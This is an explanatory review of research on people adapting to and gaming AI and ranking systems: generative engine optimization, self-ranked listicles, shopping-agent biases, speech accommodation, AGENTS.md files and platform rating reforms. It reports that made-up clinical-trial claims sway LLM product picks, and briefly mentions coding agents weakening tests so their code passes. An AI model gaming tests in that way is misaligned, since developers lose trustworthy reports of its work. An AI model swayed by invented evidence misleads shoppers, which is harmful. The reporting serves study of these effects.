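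Later tests were less encouraging. A benchmark called C-SEO Bench tested various methods in six subject areas, and only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject had a significantly positive effect. At the usual 5% threshold, luck alone would make one or two of 54 useless combinations look helpful. The gains also shrank as more pages used the same method.

Another test, SAGEO Arena, included the retrieval stage and found that rewriting the main text of pages made engines 9% less likely to retrieve them and 6% less likely to cite them in the end. A rewrite can therefore make a page more quotable and still reduce its citations. For example, if a rewrite raises the chance of citation after retrieval from 50% to 60% but lowers the chance of retrieval from 10% to 8%, the overall chance of citation falls from 5% to 4.8%.

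There is even less evidence about how optimization affects visits. On one website, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owner optimized some of the pages, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After adjusting for this growth, the researchers estimated that optimization had multiplied visits by 1.82. However, when they repeated the analysis as if the optimization had happened at other times, they found effects this large fairly often (p = 0.16).

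Martinez concludes that no technique in the 45 studies had shown a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page or on what readers do next. Hardly any of the studies measured visits, so this doesn't prove that GEO never works. The most reliable influences on citation were how relevant the page was to the question and how high the engine placed it among the pages it gave the model. In one experiment with conflicting sources, whether a page addressed the question directly influenced models more than scientific references or a neutral tone did. Answering the question clearly will therefore probably help a page, even if the answer is wrong.

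### Twenty rounds of rewriting by AI models

Most GEO studies change a page once, while real competitors keep adjusting. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of such adjustments. AI models did all the rewriting, so the simulation shows what repeated optimization can do to text but not how human writers would behave.

The documents covered six domains. For retail, video games and books, a model recommended products, and for web, news and debate, it ranked documents that might answer a question. Each domain had 20 queries, with five to ten competing documents for each. Every round went as follows:

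1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times, in shuffled order, and the researchers averaged the results.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of headings and density of citations. It picked the five features that best separated the two groups.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked documents to bring them closer to the winners on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing.

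At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Using three separate models reduced the risk that a judge would favour its own writing.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether documents that resembled the winners were also better. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the documents by resemblance gives the same order as ranking them by quality, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

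| Domain | Average quality, start | Average quality, round 20 | Link with quality, start | Link with quality, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.51 | 3.62 | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| Video games | 2.27 | 2.23 | 0.129 | 0.062 |
| Books | 3.02 | 2.84 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Web | 2.91 | 2.83 | 0.202 | 0.095 |
| News | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.164 | 0.060 |
| Debate | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.104 | 0.039 |

The link weakened in all six domains, while average quality barely changed in most of them. Goodhart's law would predict this. Once mediocre documents match the winners' length and headings, those features are less useful for identifying good documents, even if no document has got worse.

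The link was weak from the start, though, and it didn't fall steadily. In news it was 0.191 after round 15, higher than at the start, and then dropped to 0.060. Answers can also get worse for readers while document scores stay stable. By the end, the ranking model's answers from the web documents covered about 15 percentage points less of a checklist of important points, although the documents' average quality had fallen by only 0.08.

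In one of two controls testing whether the ranking was responsible, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote documents toward randomly chosen targets instead of the winners' features. The link changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main simulation. This is fairly good evidence that chasing the ranking reduces the link more than rewriting alone does. The evidence is weakest for debate, where the link in the control started at 0.009 and had almost no room to fall.

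The other control involved no rewriting, so the documents stayed exactly as similar to one another as before. In the main simulation, documents didn't become much more alike, although the framework's full name includes the word "homogenization". This may be because GPT-5.4-mini received only targets for features and never saw the winning text, whereas students in ranking competitions copied passages from the winner.

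The ranking seems a reasonable stand-in for visibility, since documents the model cited in its answers outranked uncited ones in about 85% of comparisons. The quality scores are a rougher measure. When three people rated 60 of the documents, their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with Claude's. An audit found invented facts in 3.4% of rewrites, despite the instructions. On the real web, companies update their ranking software, and writers have to guess which features it rewards.

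### Lists that put their publisher first

Companies are already writing for AI answer engines, though researchers haven't settled which techniques work. The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* (2026) describes at least 60 ranked lists on the blog of Shopify, which sells software for online shops. Shopify comes first in all of them, including "10 Best Ecommerce Platforms for Small Business in 2026". The design platform Figma has published at least six lists with its own products on top, and the project-management company ClickUp has published nearly 300. A Figma spokesperson said the lists help people understand how its product compares with others.

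A list in which a company ranks its own products suits an answer engine because it directly answers a question like "what is the best e-commerce platform?" Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* found that about 11% of 232,000 citations went to such lists. The share was about 4% in ChatGPT and 10–11% in Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. Peec AI saw no sign that AI search was systematically filtering these lists out.

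In contrast, *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, an analysis of more than two million citations by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that citations of self-serving lists fell by 30% in a month. The two analyses used different prompts and may cover different periods. Citations also vary so much that a one-month fall may not last.

A citation also doesn't mean that the engine recommends the company that wrote the list. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Lily Ray checked Google's AI Overviews for 100 searches for the best business products on three dates between April and June 2026. Ray warns that ranking yourself first "could be a vote for your rivals". This could happen if the engine discounts a company's praise of itself but still picks up competitors' names from the list. Shopify's lists could then advertise other platforms.

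### Famous brands and invented evidence

Well-known companies may have an advantage before they write anything. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose among ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When the products differed only in brand name, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials.

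This advantage often disappeared when an invented brand had slightly better ratings. In comparisons of two products, an invented brand rated 0.1 of a star higher won 64% of the time on average. The rate varied widely by model, from 92% with GPT and 83% with Gemini to only 22% with Claude. Even when its rating lead was larger, the invented brand won at most 42.5% of the time with Claude.

When the products were identical, adding a made-up clinical trial or similar claim of authority to the unknown brand's description also made it win 73% of the time, compared with 12% for warnings of limited stock. Chu and Hou estimate that the false evidence had the same effect as an extra 0.17 of a star. The most aggressive claims raised the unknown brand's win rate to 92.5% with GPT but lowered it to 8.8% with Claude, so sellers can't assume that the same exaggeration will work on every model.

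The benefit also depended on how many competitors did the same. The table shows the results when some of the nine unknown brands used invented evidence. The last column shows the known brand's lost recommendations divided equally among the brands that used such evidence.

| Unknown brands using invented evidence | Known brand's share of recommendations | Average share for each brand using it |
|---|---|---|
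| 0 | 100% | None used it |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Unknown brands that kept an honest description while others used invented evidence got no recommendations in 1,414 trials. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all end up worse off if everyone defects. The comparison is only partly right, because the unknown brands had no recommendations to lose. When all nine lie, each gets 0.7% of recommendations instead of none, so lying might still be worthwhile for them. Shoppers are harmed more, since they now read nine invented claims and usually get the same recommendation as before.

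These experiments gave the models a complete list of products, but a real answer engine may never retrieve the famous real brand. In a small test with a retrieval stage, the real brand's description usually matched the query poorly. When the model received only the five best matches, the real brand wasn't among them and got no recommendations.

Studies of open-ended questions also disagree about how much fame helps. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that commercial AI search engines strongly favour popular brands, both from memory and in the pages they cite. But *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that six models often left out large, established brands when asked only about a product category. Brands that people searched for more on Google were more prominent in the answers, while advertising spending added little. Both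 findings can be true if a model names only a few brands, because a large company may not be among the most talked about. Some omitted brands appeared once the prompt described what the buyer needed. A company left out of general answers may therefore do better to explain whom its product suits than to call it the best.

### What shopping agents choose

A shopping agent is an AI model that picks a product for someone and may also buy it. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what these agents choose. The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, and the researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels.

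The agents, which ran on 2025 models, preferred products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. They were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored" and much more likely to choose those labelled "Overall Pick". For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, the "Overall Pick" label raised that chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

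Position mattered a great deal, even though it said nothing about the product. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the two on the right. The researchers' model of these choices gives each product a score. For Claude, being in the top row adds 1.224 points, and price subtracts 1.623 times its logarithm. A seller who moves up a row could therefore multiply the price by:

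exp(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1

and keep the same chance of a sale. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and strong position effects remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. They also changed without warning. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Anything a seller learns about an agent's habits may stop being true after the next update.

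Sellers usually can't choose their product's position, but they can change its description. In each of eight product categories, Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent without inventing features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites had no detectable effect, and the average gain came largely from a quarter of the cases, including a phone cover that gained 23.6 points with Gemini. Only one seller's description was rewritten at a time, so the gains might shrink if competitors rewrote theirs too, as gains did in Chu and Hou's experiment.

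### Have real sellers adapted?

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of adaptation in more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then trained another model to predict the decision from the listing's text. The better the prediction, the more usable information the text contained for an AI model. They measured this information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options.

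Listings from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 contained 0.645 bits on average. Later listings averaged 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the largest possible increase. The increase was sharp just after the release, faded over the following year and resumed after ChatGPT became able to search live listings in October 2024. A survey found almost no change in how useful the listings were to people.

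That timing is suggestive, but few people can have been using AI models to shop in early 2023. The data are also a snapshot from November 2025, so they include older listings only if those had survived until then. But if survival explained the result, the measure should probably have been rising before 2022 too, and it was flat.

A listing with more usable information isn't necessarily more persuasive. For example, the word "junk" makes a rejection easier to predict. Among products that the AI would select, each extra bit of usable information was associated with 15.5% more customer reviews, a rough indication of sales, after the researchers controlled for differences between sellers and the age of the listing. At that rate, the average increase of 0.143 bits would correspond to only about 2% more reviews. Frey and Ethayarajh don't claim that sellers were trying to influence AI agents, and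 they note that some may simply have imitated successful competitors.

### Whether models prefer text that a model wrote

Sellers could adapt with very little effort if AI models simply preferred AI-written text, as they seemed to when choosing between résumé summaries. The evidence from shopping is weaker because the model that rewrote product descriptions for Allouah and colleagues also had information on how well competing products sold, and no person with the same information wrote a version for comparison. The rewrites that worked may have done so because this information helped the model choose what to emphasize, rather than because they read like AI writing.

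Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini reword older Etsy listings without changing the facts. This made the AI's choices only 0.019 bits more predictable, so AI-style prose alone can't explain the much larger rise, although the test didn't measure which wording the AI preferred. A detector also classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written.

Answer engines don't obviously favour AI text either. In an audit described by Martinez, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 web pages as AI-generated, within the range of estimates for the whole web. To test this fairly for product pages or research summaries, researchers would give a person and a model the same facts and goal, then see which text other models choose and whether human readers agree.

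## How people adjust to AI systems they talk to and work with

Sellers who rewrite a listing for a shopping agent want it to pick their product, and applicants who stress their analytical side want an AI assessor to pick them. People who talk to a voice assistant or give work to an AI agent usually just want it to understand them and do the job, but they change their behaviour too. Accommodation means adjusting one's speech, writing or work to suit an AI system. People do this sometimes deliberately and sometimes without noticing.

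### Speaking to a voice assistant

*Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research showing that adults often speak louder and more slowly to machines than to people. Some of that research used recorded voices, so Cohn and colleagues set up a live comparison. They had 117 adults and children aged 7 to 12 say sentences to Amazon's Alexa and to a human experimenter. The experimenter asked the same scripted questions as Alexa and made the same staged mistakes, such as hearing "bead" instead of "beat".

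People drew out their sentences and raised their pitch more for Alexa than for a person. Both changes resemble how people talk in a noisy room. When the listener misheard them, people drew out their sentences and raised their pitch further, whether the listener was Alexa or a person. Children raised their pitch for Alexa more than adults did, especially after it misheard them. Cohn and colleagues think this is because speech software misunderstands children more often. In one study they cite, a voice assistant responded correctly to only half of the questions from children aged 5 to 10. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare children who had often been misunderstood with children who hadn't.

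Slowing down may be only partly useful. *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools* found that Alexa recognised words less accurately when people spoke fast than when they spoke at a normal speed. This supports not rushing, but it doesn't show that speaking more slowly than normal helps.

### Who does the adjusting

Speech software doesn't work equally well for everyone. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, cite a test of software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, in which error rates were up to twice as high for Black Americans as for white Americans. A doubled error rate matters most in longer commands. Suppose the software gets 5% of one person's words wrong and 10% of another's, each command has eight words, and one wrong word spoils it. If the errors are independent, the chances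 of success are:

0.95⁸ ≈ 66% and 0.90⁸ ≈ 43%

The first person has to repeat about a third of their commands, and the second more than half.

Mengesha and colleagues asked 30 Black Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke so the technology would understand them. One spoke very clearly and avoided slang. Having to do this bothered 20 of the 30 and frustrated 16. The study can't show how common such changes are, because the researchers chose only people who already blamed the technology's errors on the way they spoke.

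*It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among 30 older Black adults in lower-income areas who tried asking a Google Home speaker about health. Many felt they had to code-switch, or change from their usual dialect to a more standard English. If they didn't, they could get a wrong answer to a medical question.

Non-native speakers have more varied reasons to adjust. Harrington and colleagues cite research in which some used standard English with voice assistants to practise it, or to come across as upwardly mobile. Adjusting can also lead to misunderstandings, because people make mistakes in unfamiliar phrasing that the assistant then misinterprets. The evidence on accents is more indirect. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, a research review, reports that second-language accents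 can increase recognition errors and suggests that users may shift towards more Western accents.

In all these cases, the people whom the software understands worst do most of the adjusting. A company could spare them this work by training its software on more kinds of speech. But it may not see the need, because a command that succeeds after someone changes their accent probably looks like any other success in its records. These studies are several years old, so they can't show how much worse current software understands some speakers than others.

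Accent isn't a problem when people type to an AI system, but they still make some adjustments. In a survey reported in *What should I say?* (2024), people felt they departed from their natural sentence structure with AI chatbots, though less than with voice assistants.

### Picking up a chatbot's words

Unlike people who code-switch for a voice assistant, people who pick up words that a chatbot uses often may not know they are doing it. The best-known example is "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more than people did.

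Written text is poor evidence that people imitate chatbots, because the writer may have pasted in a chatbot's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and later extended the data to April 2026. They used software to pick out about 825,000 episodes of unscripted conversation. To find the words that ChatGPT favoured, they had OpenAI's models edit texts written before ChatGPT's release and counted which words became more common.

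Words come in and out of fashion anyway, so a rise after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could be a coincidence. For each word, the researchers built what statisticians call a synthetic control. They mixed other words, which the models neither favoured nor avoided, in proportions that matched the word's ups and downs before the release. The mix then gave an estimate of how common the word would have been without ChatGPT:

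effect = (share of episodes with the word / share predicted by the mix) − 1

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the mix predicted (for example, 144 of every 10,000 episodes instead of 100). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, while use of the word fell slightly in sports podcasts.

Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough that the period studied ended before ChatGPT existed. The words the models favour barely changed in frequency at those dates, whereas 28 of the 36 most favoured became more common after the real release. Together these checks make coincidence unlikely, but they don't show how the words spread. A podcaster could have picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with it or from a colleague.

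*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller and less conclusive study, compared word use on 17 podcasts before and after 2022, in a sample of 22 million words. On average, 20 words associated with AI became about 23% more common, while their synonyms rose by only about 3%. But two of the 20 words, "crucial" and "realm", became significantly less common. "Align" had one of the clearest increases, but this may be because people on technology podcasts talked more about aligning AI with human values. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

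Yakura and colleagues tested imitation directly in an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to use one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup", and chose the word at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

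This is strong evidence that people can copy a chatbot without noticing, though it covers minutes rather than months. Earlier studies that the researchers cite found that people copy each other's words in conversation by a similar amount, so this evidence doesn't show that chatbots are especially influential.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and by early 2026 was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word after hearing it was a sign of AI writing. Newer OpenAI models also use it much less, so people may just have come across it less often. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common, which would make sense if people avoid only the words they have been warned about.

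### What has changed in writing

Changes in writing are easier to detect than to explain. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) counted "enhance" 14 times in student reports from before chatbots and 122 times in later ones. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of AI writing had become more common in news writing, while comparable words had not. Either change could come from people imitating AI, pasting in its text or both. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a large computing conference, warns that vocabulary shifts combine changes in how people write with changes in who writes.

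*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the shift in word use affected slightly more than a thousand words in scientific papers, with the strongest effect in computer science and almost none in mathematics. It calls this negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in its data. That comparison understates the change, because it gives the same weight to a misprint that appears once and to "good", one of the plain words that became less common.

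### Writing instructions for coding agents

Programmers have changed their work for AI more visibly than most people. A coding agent often starts a task without knowing a project's habits, so developers write them down in a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such a file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular.

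The typical set of instructions has about 800 words. Many of the rules, such as how to build the software or describe a change, would be familiar to a new employee. About half the projects tell the agent to check its work before declaring it done. A few forbid agents to weaken a test so that their code will pass. Teachers worry about this kind of gaming with autograders.

These files need upkeep. Developers had edited 82% of the sets in Zarzycki's census at least once after creating them. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Agent READMEs* that files of this kind grow through frequent, small additions. Instructions can mislead the agent if nobody updates them when the code changes. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check of 356 projects, 23% of which had outdated references to code. Agents do some of the writing, however. About a third of the sets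 in Zarzycki's census showed signs of being created with a generator, copied text or an AI tool.

It isn't clear that this work helps. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 programming tasks from projects with instruction files. The success rate was 2.4% higher on average with files written by developers and 2% lower with files written by AI, but either difference could easily be due to chance. AI-written files also made the tasks over 20% more expensive.

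The agents did follow the instructions, which led them to explore and test more, so some of the extra cost came from agents doing what the files' writers wanted. The study measured success by whether the agents' work passed a set of tests, but many rules concern things such tests can't detect, such as message format or code style. Developers who care about those may find the file worthwhile even if the agent solves no more tasks.

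Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on success, but used at most 17 tasks per agent. Khatri estimates that a study of that size would miss even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time. One file did seem to save time. It included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes, and Claude ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner. With only five tasks, that difference could be chance.

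Some developers have reorganised their documentation for AI agents. Every chapter of the documentation described in *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026) ends with a section for agents that lists commands, tests and known failures. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) advises researchers to arrange a project so that a new colleague or an agent can find their way around it in under a minute. Such advice often rests on guesses about what agents need. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and never saw an agent explicitly check its code against the documentation. Only 1.3% of the agents' interactions with documentation involved the technical reference pages that documentation research has concentrated on. A clear layout still helps new colleagues, even if agents turn out not to need it.

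There is much less evidence about meetings. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), feedback from an AI agent called Emily, such as suggestions to balance who spoke, changed how people took part. They were trying to include their colleagues rather than make the meeting easier for software to follow, so this doesn't show whether people now speak differently for an AI note-taker.

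### Acting more fairly to train an AI

People may also adjust because of what an AI will learn from them. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool (2024) ran five experiments with this game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Players who thought their decisions would train an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary by Washington University in St. Louis.

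The players may have wanted to teach the AI to be fair, but the researchers didn't ask about their motives. Kool thinks the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Either way, an AI trained on these decisions would overestimate how strict people usually are about fairness. Surprisingly, the players stayed stricter after learning that their decisions no longer trained the AI. The AI might therefore have become a more accurate model of them, at least while the habit lasted.

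### When people don't adjust

People sometimes keep working as they did before they had an AI agent. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes an industrial trial in which researchers prepared three special skills for a coding agent, but the developers used them only once. The developers also didn't show the agent any example code from the project, though they asked it to make changes as small as adding a comma. The agent was new to them, and they rated its helpfulness as neutral. They may not have known which adjustments would help, or may not have had time to learn.

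College admissions officers had more practice at their task and less reason to change. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two models of about equal accuracy scored every applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10, and officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

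That sounds like almost nothing, but only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. An increase of 0.42 points is about a tenth of that. With a standard error of 0.33 points, the data are compatible with no effect or with an increase of about a quarter:

(0.42 + 1.96 × 0.33) / 3.96 ≈ 27%

The experiment therefore rules out a large influence better than a moderate one. It also can't show what the officers would have done without any score, because they saw one for every applicant. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and no score had automatic consequences. Other experts have been easier to sway. In a study of Virginia courts that Lee and colleagues cite, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, though they used the scores less over time.

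### AI systems adapt to people too

The company behind an AI system can also change it to suit its users. In early 2025, most projects that added instructions for agents for the first time started with CLAUDE.md, the file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads. By the middle of 2026, most projects adding them for the first time started with AGENTS.md, a format shared by several tools. Claude Code began to support AGENTS.md in September 2026, after this shift, according to Zarzycki.

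In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers too often test AI as if the people around it will stay the same. They also point out that a company can change a model within days, while people's skills and routines may take months or years to catch up. Someone who learned to speak slowly and in a different accent to an old voice assistant may keep doing so long after an update has made it unnecessary, because they would have to risk being misunderstood again to find out.

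## Which changes to scoring and ranking have reduced gaming and harm

A company can change how it scores people as easily as it can update an AI model, and it often does so because people have learned to game the old score. A change succeeds if it works in real use, reduces gaming or harm without causing greater harm elsewhere, and keeps doing so after people adjust. Many changes meet one or two of these conditions, but it is hard to find one that clearly meets all three.

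### Replacing stars with thumbs

On a home-services platform in the United States and Canada, non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that White workers earned. The platform used customers' ratings to calculate pay, and White workers averaged 4.79 stars while non-White workers averaged 4.72. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, which summarizes a 2025 *Nature* paper by Sora Jun, Tristan Botelho and two colleagues, notes that a difference of one decimal point can move a gig worker into a lower pay bracket.

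The platform then switched from five stars to a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing it. After the switch, White and non-White workers got positive ratings at almost the same rate, 95.9% and 95.4%, and the income gap disappeared, at least for new workers. The researchers analysed 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings.

This could happen even if customers' attitudes stayed the same. Suppose a customer would give five stars to a White plumber and four to an equally good non-White one. Both now get a thumbs up, so the customer cannot express a small prejudice. The scale may also change how customers judge the work. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own account, describes online experiments in which people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-White workers low ratings more often on a five-star scale. These people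 rated non-White workers more favourably on the same scale when told to consider only whether the work was good or bad.

The field evidence is fairly strong because the change came without warning. Anything else that closed the gap would have had to start at about the same time and help non-White workers more than White ones. The income result adds less than it seems to, because the platform calculated pay from ratings, so more equal ratings would automatically make pay more equal. Complaints or repeat bookings would be a better check, and could also show whether customers had lost useful information. The researchers think customers lost little, since 85% of them already gave five stars, but a thumbs-up can't distinguish an excellent plumber from a competent one.

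The study covered only men, so the effect on women is unknown. The new scale also doesn't prevent bargaining, because a worker can ask for a thumbs up as easily as for five stars.

### Hiding what the other side wrote

Hosts and guests on Airbnb review each other. Before 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as someone submitted it, so whoever wrote second could return a compliment or retaliate. A guest who found a dirty flat had a reason to say nothing, because the host could answer an honest review with a bad one.

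*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports a large experiment on Airbnb that tested a different rule. The site hid each review until both guest and host had written one or, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, until two weeks after checkout. The host therefore had to write without knowing what the guest had said.

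People wrote more reviews under the new rule, perhaps because they had to submit one to see the other. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* reports in its abstract that retaliation, mutual praise and ratings all fell. We would expect lower ratings if people had become more honest. However, Andrey Fradkin later wrote that the researchers had failed to detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. More honest reviews may therefore not help guests choose better flats.

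Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, report that employers on a freelance platform gave candid private feedback only until the platform made the scores public. The platform presumably collected the feedback partly to inform customers, but it lost much of the candour when it began to do so.

Airbnb also tried paying for reviews. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) studied an experiment that offered guests at some places without any reviews a $25 coupon to write one. The coupon brought in more reviews, and harsher ones, but these results alone don't show that the reviews were more honest or that the coupon worked.

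*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* followed listings for a year to test the effect of offering guests a coupon for writing a review. The coupon didn't change the number of nights booked, and guests' later experiences were no better. Fradkin's blog post of the same name also reports a fall in measures of how well guests and listings suited each other. The likely reason is that the paid reviews were less closely related to quality than the voluntary ones, since a review can be harsh because the flat was bad or because the guest was hard to please.

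All of these changes affect the raters. Airbnb's hidden reviews also affect the people being rated, because hosts and guests rate each other and neither can threaten to retaliate with a bad review. But none of these studies shows that workers or hosts provided better service. There is better evidence of improved service from Uber, where drivers who received detailed information about their trips drove better than a control group.

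### Google's updates

Google has often changed its ranking to stop a particular tactic. In February 2011 it released Panda, which lowered the ranking of sites with thin or copied text. Google said Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. In April 2012 it released Penguin to counter keyword stuffing and link schemes, and said this update affected about 3.1% of searches in English.

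These percentages measure how much the results changed, not how much they improved. Data from a browser extension that let people block sites from their results provided a more useful figure. Google said that Panda acted against 84% of the few dozen sites people blocked most often. The update didn't use the blocking data, so the data is a separate check on it, but Google did the counting, and people who install such an extension may dislike different sites from everyone else.

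Penguin also created a new risk that someone would buy bad links to a competitor's site to lower its ranking. In late 2012, Google introduced a tool that let site owners disown links. In 2016, it changed Penguin to mostly discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site, so someone who bought them to harm a competitor would waste the money.

In March 2024 Google banned three more practices: mass-producing pages mainly to rank, buying expired web addresses for their reputation, and using a trusted site's reputation to rank somebody else's content. It predicted that its changes would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%, and a month later it reported a 45% reduction. Its announcements didn't explain how it measured this, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The ban on mass production applies whether people or software write the pages, so later figures for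 AI text in Google's results can't show whether that ban worked. Those figures may include carefully edited AI articles that the ban allows, and they leave out mass-produced pages written by people.

The independent, year-long study of product searches found that spam often fell after an update, but that affiliate pages then gradually returned. Google's updates therefore do best on the first condition, since they operate in the largest search engine with a lot of money at stake, and worst on the third. They may still have helped, because results might have been much worse without them.

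### Catching nonsense essays

In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe how ETS got its scoring program, e-rater, to recognise nonsense from Perelman's essay generator, BABEL. They generated 106,239 nonsense essays for 100 real test questions, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater gave somewhat lower marks on some tasks, but they were still much too high.

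They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on these essays and about 97,000 real ones with similar marks. It used e-rater's measurements of each essay and made no mistakes on 41,260 essays kept back for testing. The task was easy because the nonsense essays used such rare words that their vocabulary measurements hardly overlapped with those of the real essays.

Cahill and colleagues ran the classifier on 434,656 exam essays to find out how often it would flag real students' work. They report 76 flags in their abstract, but their detailed breakdown adds up to 90. Of those 90, 76 came from one task, in which people taking an English test compared two sources. The classifier flagged about one essay in 1,800 on that task and one in 21,000 on the other four tasks. Human markers had given 89 of the 90 flagged essays the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score,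 and had given the other a 2.

The harm to honest students is probably small, especially since ETS would send a flagged exam essay to a second human marker. In the published example of a flagged essay, the writer misuses several long words and misspells many others, which suggests that the students wrongly flagged are mostly those struggling with English.

It is less clear that the filter prevents any gaming, since Cahill and colleagues agree with Perelman that a student is unlikely to produce such text in an exam. Essays that mix a little nonsense with reasonable writing would be harder to catch. So Cahill and colleagues also tested a more general measure of whether an essay's words belong together:

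cohesion = average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words

The similarity values between words come from a language model trained on news stories. "Snow" and "winter" get a high value, and "holiday" and "gluttony" probably a low one. Nonsense essays had lower average similarity than real ones on all five tasks. On four of them, the most cohesive nonsense essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive real ones. On the fifth, which compared two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably, so any cut-off would miss some nonsense or flag some honest students.

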